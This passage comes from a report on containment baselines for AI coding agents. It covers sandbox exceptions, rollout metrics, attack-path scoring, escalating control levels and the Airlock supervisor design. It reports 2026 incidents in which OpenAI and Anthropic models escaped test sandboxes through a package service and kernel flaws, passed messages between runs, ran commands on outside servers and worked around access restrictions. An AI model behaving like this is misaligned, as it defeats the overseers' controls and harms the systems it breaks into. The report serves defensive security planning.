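Magpie makes the set-up fairly easy to adopt. One guided procedure installs it, with a confirmation prompt before each change to the system. A second checks every part and marks it as passed, failed or doubtful. A third finds settings that are out of date after an update. Verification stops with an error if Claude Code is older than a stated minimum version. The terminal shows "NO SANDBOX" when the protection is off, so developers can see that a session is unprotected.

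The example also shows containment being relaxed for convenience. GitHub's command-line program `gh` can't access its stored login from inside the sandbox, so Magpie runs it outside. Commands that change something on GitHub still need approval, and the agent may not print the login token. Several of Magpie's own tools also run outside the sandbox. Point 1 of the policy clause would require a company to record each of these as an exception or replace the stored login with a credential broker.

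Magpie has to persuade each contributor to install the set-up, because an open-source project doesn't manage its contributors' laptops. A company that manages its workers' laptops could distribute the same settings centrally, which is the difference between the third and fourth steps above.

### Exceptions that end

Some legitimate work will not fit the baseline. *SideKernel*, for instance, runs Linux inside its microVM and so can't test native Mac applications. Suppose a team wants an unattended agent to test its Mac application and install new packages as it goes. The table of minimum boundaries earlier in this report requires a microVM for such an agent, but the company's microVMs run only Linux. The team needs an exception, with the four entries that the policy clause requires:

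| Part | Useful entry | Useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of the Mac team, who can stop the agent | "Engineering" |
| Reason | The approved microVM cannot run Mac applications | "Needed for productivity" |
| Substitute control | A separate Mac with no other data or credentials, behind the same network rules, which the team resets after each task | "The developer will check each command" |
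| Expiry date | 1 March, when the platform team expects to offer Mac virtual machines | "Until further notice" |

The owner should be a person rather than a department, so that someone can be reached at night. Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the consultancy Avanade, told IT Brew that he lets no agent go live without a named person to contact if it breaks, and that the question of who that is often has no real answer.

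The substitute control should limit the same harm as the missing one. Here the sandbox would have kept the agent away from other data, and using a Mac that holds no other data does much the same. A promise to approve each command is a poor substitute because people often approve commands without checking them carefully, and nobody is there to approve an unattended agent's commands.

Expiry works best when it is automatic. If the credential broker stores the expiry date, the agent loses its access on that day unless someone renews the exception, whereas a date kept only in a spreadsheet has no effect until someone checks it. Someone other than the owner should approve each renewal and ask what has changed since the last one.

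### A roll-out to 1,000 developers

The following figures are invented. A company has 1,000 developers, each with one coding agent. It completes the pilot and log-only steps early in the first quarter and begins to switch the sandbox on by default, team by team. It introduces central settings in the second quarter and refusal in the third. No exception may last longer than 90 days.

| At the end of the quarter | First | Second | Third |
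|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a verified sandbox | 350 | 780 | 940 |
| Agents with an open exception | 50 | 120 | 45 |
| Agents with neither | 600 | 100 | 15 |

Because of the 90-day limit, every exception that is open at the end of one quarter expires during the next. The company can therefore follow what became of each one:

| During the quarter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions that expired | 0 | 50 | 120 |
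| … and the agent moved into the sandbox | 0 | 30 | 85 |
| … and the owner obtained a renewal | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| … and nobody acted | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| New exceptions | 50 | 105 | 20 |

Open exceptions more than double in the second quarter. This is mostly a good sign, though it may alarm management. The number of agents with neither a sandbox nor an exception fell by 500 in those three months, and some of those agents were bound to need the extra time an exception allows. An increase in the third quarter would be worrying, because the platform team should have fixed the common problems by then.

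Coverage at the end is 94%, or 98.5% if the 45 agents with exceptions are counted as compliant. The policy allows them to be counted this way, but they still run without the full controls, so managers should report both numbers.

The 25 renewals in the third quarter deserve the closest look. If 18 of them were granted for the same reason, such as a local database that the sandbox can't reach, one new capability profile would make most of the renewals unnecessary. The 10 expired exceptions that nobody acted on account for most of the 15 agents with neither the baseline nor a current exception. At the refusal step, these agents should no longer be able to get credentials. If they still can, the company isn't enforcing the refusal it recorded.

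The example is too simple because developers often use more than one agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 91.1% of developers used at least two coding agents and 73.8% used at least three. A company that counts developers will mark someone as covered when only one of their three agents is in a sandbox. It should count each combination of developer and agent, and list high-tier agents separately, because a single uncovered agent with production access can matter more than 40 uncovered agents without it.

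### Should a company ban agents until the controls exist?

Banning an agent until its sandbox works prevents it from doing damage in the meantime and removes the temptation to postpone security. In the survey that Zorz describes, 62% of respondents said their organisations had deployed AI before the safeguards were in place, and a team that already depends on an agent will resist new limits on it.

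Huszcza opposes banning agents. He thinks the business will adopt them anyway, leaving the security team with the same risk and less information about it. A developer who would have used the company's coding agent might instead paste source code into a personal account at home, outside the company's proxy and logs. He considers approving everything and adding some monitoring even worse than a ban. He works for Snyk, which has a commercial interest in companies adopting agents.

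His argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In the Salt Labs survey, 33% of respondents had found an unauthorised, shadow or misconfigured MCP server in the past year, but that figure mixes hidden servers with badly configured official ones. Since 86% of the organisations surveyed used at least one agent, hidden use seems to occur even where agents are allowed. Showing that bans cause hidden use would require comparing similar companies with and without a ban, or the same company before and after one.

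The outcome probably depends on whether the company can enforce the ban. It can keep a refund agent away from the payment service by refusing to issue a credential, which employees can't easily get round. But developers can still use coding agents on their private laptops, so a general ban on coding agents will be least effective where the tools are most popular. A company without controls could therefore ban unattended agents and any agent with production access straight away, while offering developers a basic sandbox for supervised work. The ban should have an expiry date and an owner, like any other exception. If the controls still don't exist by that date, the owner has to explain why.

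## Raising the requirements as attackers and models improve

A containment baseline can become too weak even if nobody changes a setting, because attackers learn, models get better at finding flaws, and new tools give agents more ways to reach the outside world. Someone has to decide regularly which requirements to tighten, and buying a stronger sandbox is often the wrong first step.

### The easiest remaining path

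How hard it is for an attacker to cause a given harm depends on the easiest path to it, so a company that only makes a different path harder does not make the harm harder to cause.

Take an early version of the parser agent's deployment, in which the agent runs in a container and the proxy checks only the domain of each request. An attacker wants the company's source code and has four ways to get it:

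| Path | What the attacker needs | What changes if a microVM replaces the container |
|---|---|---|
| Injection through an approved domain | A bug report with planted instructions, and an account on the approved code host | Nothing, because the agent still uploads the code through a permitted connection |
| Stolen token | A repository token that has leaked, for instance into a log, and still works | Nothing, because the attacker uses the token from another computer |
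| Poisoned tool | Control of an approved tool or of its next update | Very little, because the tool and the source code are in the same microVM |
| Kernel flaw | Code running in the container, and a working attack on the host's kernel | A lot, because the attacker must also break out of the microVM |

If the company spends three months moving the agent to a microVM, it makes the hardest attack path harder. The attack bar stays the same, because the attacker can still get the code by filing the same bug report as before.

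If the attacker instead wants data elsewhere on the host, uploading files from inside the container won't help, and the kernel flaw may be the easiest path. If it is, the microVM would immediately make the attack harder. A company should therefore list the attack paths separately for each harm it wants to prevent.

### Earlier schemes that grade defences by attacker

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products such as smart cards, offer a way to score these paths. Evaluators estimate the "attack potential" an attack requires by adding points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment. An attack scores 0 for time if it takes a day, 4 if it takes a month and 19 if it takes more than six months. A total below 10 means an attacker with "basic" potential can succeed. The next bands are enhanced-basic (10–13), moderate (14–19) and high (20–24).

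The scores below are guesses for the parser example. Equipment scores 0 throughout, since an ordinary computer is enough.

| Path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through an approved domain | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Stolen token | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Kernel flaw, from a container | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Poisoned tool | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Kernel flaw, from a microVM | 19 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 28 |

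The microVM doubles the score of the kernel path, but the lowest score stays at 4. The company would do better to start with a proxy rule that accepts only its own account on the code host. If that rule makes the approved domain hard for attackers to use, the lowest score rises to 11. Tokens that work only from their own sandbox would raise it to 14. The microVM would raise the lowest score only after these two changes, to 17.

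These scores assume a human attacker, and better models can lower them. If a model lets a proficient attacker do in a week what used to take an expert two months, the score for the kernel path from a container falls from 14 points to 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 5, even though the company has changed nothing. Each score therefore needs to include the date it was assigned.

The Australian Signals Directorate's Essential Eight are eight measures for ordinary company IT, such as patching, backups and multi-factor authentication. Since 2021, their maturity levels have corresponded to kinds of attacker. Level one covers attackers who use widely available tools against anyone vulnerable, level two those who invest more time in a target, and level three those who adapt and rely much less on public tools. The agency advises organisations to reach the same level in all eight measures before moving to the next.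 This rule applies to agents better than the measures themselves do, but the microVM project breaks it.

RAND, a US research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. The report defines five security levels for protecting weights, the files that contain a trained model, against attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. It describes attackers by their resources. The middle category, for example, is roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. A baseline should describe attackers just as concretely, so that reviewers can agree on which ones a deployment must withstand.

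As TechRadar points out, RAND's levels concern the theft of weights and don't show whether a sandbox will contain an agent. Weights can stay on a few closely guarded machines, but a useful agent has to exchange data with other systems constantly. The agent can also attack from inside the sandbox.

### What the 2026 incidents at AI developers showed

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites evidence that agents can escape from containers and virtual machines by exploiting configuration mistakes and software bugs. The most detailed first-hand account of an escape is OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

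The OpenAI models were taking a cybersecurity test and had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service could reach the internet. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed a shared credential, blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. The next day, the outbound network controls stopped one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but that agent then got out through the package service too.

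The table lists the controls that failed or were missing, and OpenAI's changes.

| Boundary | What failed or was missing | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A shared service gave agents an indirect route to the internet | Two independent layers of network limits, and removal of the package service from this environment |
| Credentials | Many workloads shared one credential | Removal of that credential from new workloads |
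| Host | Agents took control of machines underneath their containers, once through a publicly known kernel flaw | Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code |
| Separation of runs | Agents that should have worked alone left messages for one another | Isolation, restriction or replacement of shared services |
| Clean-up | A later run regained administrator access with material left over from an earlier break-in | A full rebuild of the compromised systems |
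| Monitoring | Monitors that read the models' reasoning did not cover these tests | Such monitoring for all tool-using training and tests of its stronger models |
| Response | An alert on 27 June led responders to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run | A pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |

The parser agent also downloads packages from a company mirror, which the company should treat as part of the boundary. Agents should only be able to download from the mirror, each run should have its own credential, and no run should be able to leave anything there for another. The mirror should contact only named package registries, and the company should patch it as quickly as it patches the sandbox.

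Outsiders have checked only part of this account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

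#### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests because someone had left an internet connection open. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk security tests to stronger isolation, and now expects testers to verify the sandbox's settings before every evaluation.

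Finding these cases took a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, that an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed. The company found the relevant transcripts only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A company that deletes its logs after six months would have lost the January transcripts by August.

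Some of the actions reported in Anthropic's October post on unintended model behaviour may be closer to everyday work. Besides submitting the sensitive form and using URL shorteners, as described earlier, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

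Anthropic gives few details, partly at the affected organisations' request, so outsiders can't tell exactly which control would have prevented each case. An allowlist probably wouldn't have been enough if the website was on it. A baseline can reduce the risk by letting agents read web pages but not submit forms, and having the proxy check the final destination of shortened links.

#### How closely these tests resemble company deployments

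The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had instructed its models to attack software and had switched off safeguards that its customers get. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. In a later experiment, OpenAI's production harness and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI ran that experiment itself, and the reduction depends on the model following instructions, so a baseline can't count it as containment.

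Other conditions are common in companies, such as shared package services, shared credentials and alerts whose importance nobody recognises. The behaviour also didn't require a hacking task. In May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the linked files, so it tried to break through the package service to get them, and failed. A company's agent could easily get a task like that.

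The incidents are therefore some evidence of which boundaries may fail if a company's agent tries to get out, but little evidence of how often its agents will try.

### Four levels for agents

The Agent Baseline has no maturity model, so companies have no stages to work through. Huszcza, whose company co-wrote the baseline, acknowledged this in August 2026. He said a test that treats a young company and a global bank identically isn't much use to either.

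The four levels below combine the older schemes with the lessons from 2026. No standards body has adopted them, and nobody has tested whether they work. Each level includes the controls of the levels before it. The levels have letters to distinguish them from the three tiers, which describe how much harm an agent can do.

| Level | Attacker | Controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A. Opportunistic injection | Someone plants the same instructions in many places and waits for any agent to follow them | The minimum controls on files, processes, network, credentials and tools |
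| B. Targeted attacker | Someone chooses this company, studies its tools and keeps trying for weeks | Limits on accounts and functions at every approved service; tokens that work only from their own sandbox; alarms for refused requests; a penetration test |
| C. Well-resourced attacker | A team that can find or buy unknown flaws, or compromise a supplier | A separate kernel for every sandbox that runs code; two network limits with different software and administrators; hardened supporting services; staff on call day and night |
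| D. Capable model seeking a way out | The agent itself, which starts inside the sandbox and may work with other runs | A supervisor, credentials and logs outside the agent's virtual machine; no place where runs can leave messages; a monitor that can stop a run by itself; an escape test before deployment |

A deployment's level should be that of its weakest path. The parser agent in a microVM stays at level A if an attacker can still upload code to their own account through the approved domain.

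The right level depends on who would want to attack the deployment. Level B seems suitable for the parser agent at most software companies, but level C seems more suitable if a rival state would want the code. The refund agent also needs at least level B, because criminals can make money from it. Level D is for agents that run without the usual safeguards or have broad control over important systems.

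Level D doesn't always belong above level C. A model may have fewer resources than the team at level C, but it starts inside the sandbox. A laboratory that tests experimental models on harmless data might need the level D controls before some of those at level C. The order still makes sense for most companies, because they will face outside attackers sooner.

The company can also give an agent fewer reasons to look for a way out. Anthropic advises testers to confirm that a task is solvable, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In Anthropic's incidents, being told falsely that it had no internet access may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real. Agents should also have a way to report that a task is impossible. These measures work by influencing the model's behaviour, so they supplement the level D controls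 but do not replace them.

### Airlock and the separation of agent and supervisor

Airlock is a design from November 2026 that keeps the supervisor, the software that enforces the rules, out of the agent's reach. It uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's own operating system. One contains the agent and its tools, and the other, the Airlock machine, contains the supervisor. The design works like this:

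1. The user gives the Airlock machine the network rules, the file rules and the credentials.
2. The agent's machine has no network card or disk it can use independently. All its network traffic and file requests go to the Airlock machine.
3. When the agent requests a connection, the Airlock machine checks the rules and opens the connection itself. The agent holds only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones for approved destinations.
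4. The Airlock machine records file accesses and connections, and stores the records in an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has stored its record.

An agent that takes over its own machine's kernel still faces the same checks. The proxy in Claude Cowork can't provide this protection because it runs inside the agent's virtual machine.

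Airlock assumes that the processor, its firmware and all the software in the Airlock machine can withstand attack, and that the user writes suitable rules. The design doesn't cover physical attacks, attempts to make the system unavailable, or every hidden channel, such as signals in the timing of requests. If an attacker takes over the Airlock machine, only the records already stored in the ledger remain trustworthy. Airlock also doesn't prevent misuse of an approved service, so a rule that allows a whole domain leaves open the easiest path in the parser example.

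Abdollahi and colleagues measured the cost on 12 agent tasks, each run six times per configuration.

| Set-up | Average time per task | Increase over the ordinary set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary set-up in one virtual machine | 85.7 seconds | – |
| Airlock without the ledger | 91.4 seconds | 7% |
| Airlock with the ledger | 95.0 seconds | 11% |

The increase is small because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Local work took a third longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. The link between the two machines also carried 51 to 70% less data per second than a connection inside one machine, so tasks that transfer a lot of data may slow down more.

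These figures are approximate. No commercial processor had the necessary Arm features, so the researchers used a development board that imitates them in software. The agent's path also varied between runs, and tasks that mainly used the disk even finished 4% faster with Airlock. Four of the eight authors work at Microsoft, which runs the ledger service in the design.

A baseline can't require Airlock until suitable hardware is on sale. A company can already copy its main idea by putting the agent and the supervisor in two ordinary virtual machines. An attacker who takes over the host could then control both, so the host should run nothing else.

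### How to tighten the baseline

Each version of the baseline needs a number and a date, and each capability profile should record the version it meets. A platform team can then list every deployment that a new requirement affects. The triggers and deadlines below are examples.

| Trigger for a review | Question to answer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Do the enforcement tests still pass, and can the model find a way out? | Before the model goes into use |
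| New tool or approved destination | Does it open an easier path than the existing ones? | Before any agent can use it |
| Incident, here or at another company | Does the same path exist here? | Three working days |
| Published flaw in the sandbox, proxy or package mirror | Which deployments run the affected version? | One working day, then the patch deadline |
| Six months without a review | Have the agents' access or the likely attackers changed? | Two weeks |

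A new model needs a review even if it behaves better than its predecessor, because it may be better at finding flaws. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. A person supervises the test closely, the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second one, and the model must stop and report if it succeeds. Publicly released Claude models have safeguards against offensive security work, so an ordinary customer may learn less from this test and can use a penetration tester to find what it misses.

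#### Notice and expiry

Suppose version 2 of the baseline requires account limits at every approved service. The company could introduce it like this:

1. On 1 March the platform team publishes version 2. It explains which path the new rule closes and lists the profiles that don't comply. New deployments must comply immediately.
2. For the next 60 days, existing deployments run the rule in log-only mode.
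3. On 30 April the profiles written for version 1 expire. From the next day, the credential broker refuses to serve them unless the owner has an exception.

Without an expiry date, a profile that nobody edits could remain in use for years.

The notice period should not apply if attackers are already using a path. The company should block the path first and write the new version afterwards. Before it restarts the agents, it should list the remaining paths again and test them. In July, agents at OpenAI found another way out one day after the tests resumed.

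Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks. It required every repaired environment to pass a new review before reuse. Some flawed environments still got through because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A baseline should therefore require a written reason and a second reviewer before anyone dismisses a failed test.

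A new version of the baseline can also remove controls. If a control often blocks legitimate work and the team can't name an attack path that it closes, developers are better off without it.

### Weighing the cost against the risk avoided

Tightening containment can be expensive. OpenAI says its response to the Hugging Face attack caused significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. An ordinary company will spend far less, but it still has to choose what to fix first.

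In the following invented example, a theft of source code would cost the company €1 million.

| Change | Cost per year | Yearly chance of theft by this path | Expected loss avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account limits at the approved domain | €40,000 | Falls from 10% to 1% | €90,000 |
| MicroVM instead of a container | €60,000 | Falls from 1% to 0.1% | €9,000 |

The account limits are worth their cost. The microVM is not, but it would be if the host also held sufficiently valuable customer data. It reduces the chance of a loss by 0.9 percentage points, so it pays for itself if a break-in to the host would cost more than €60,000 / 0.009, or about €6.7 million. Nobody knows the true percentages, but managers can probably judge whether the data on a server is worth more than that.

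The calculation works best for opportunistic attackers, who usually move on when an attack fails. A targeted attacker who can't use the approved domain may look for a leaked token instead. In that case, the account limits prevent less than €90,000 of expected loss, and the company gets the full benefit of the limits only if it also closes the other easy paths.

The largest cost may be developers' lost time, which does not appear in the security budget. If a new rule takes five minutes a week from each of 1,000 developers, the company loses about 83 hours of work every week. At €80 an hour and 46 working weeks, that comes to about €307,000 a year, several times the price of the microVMs. The company can measure this loss during the log-only period and correct the rule before enforcing it.
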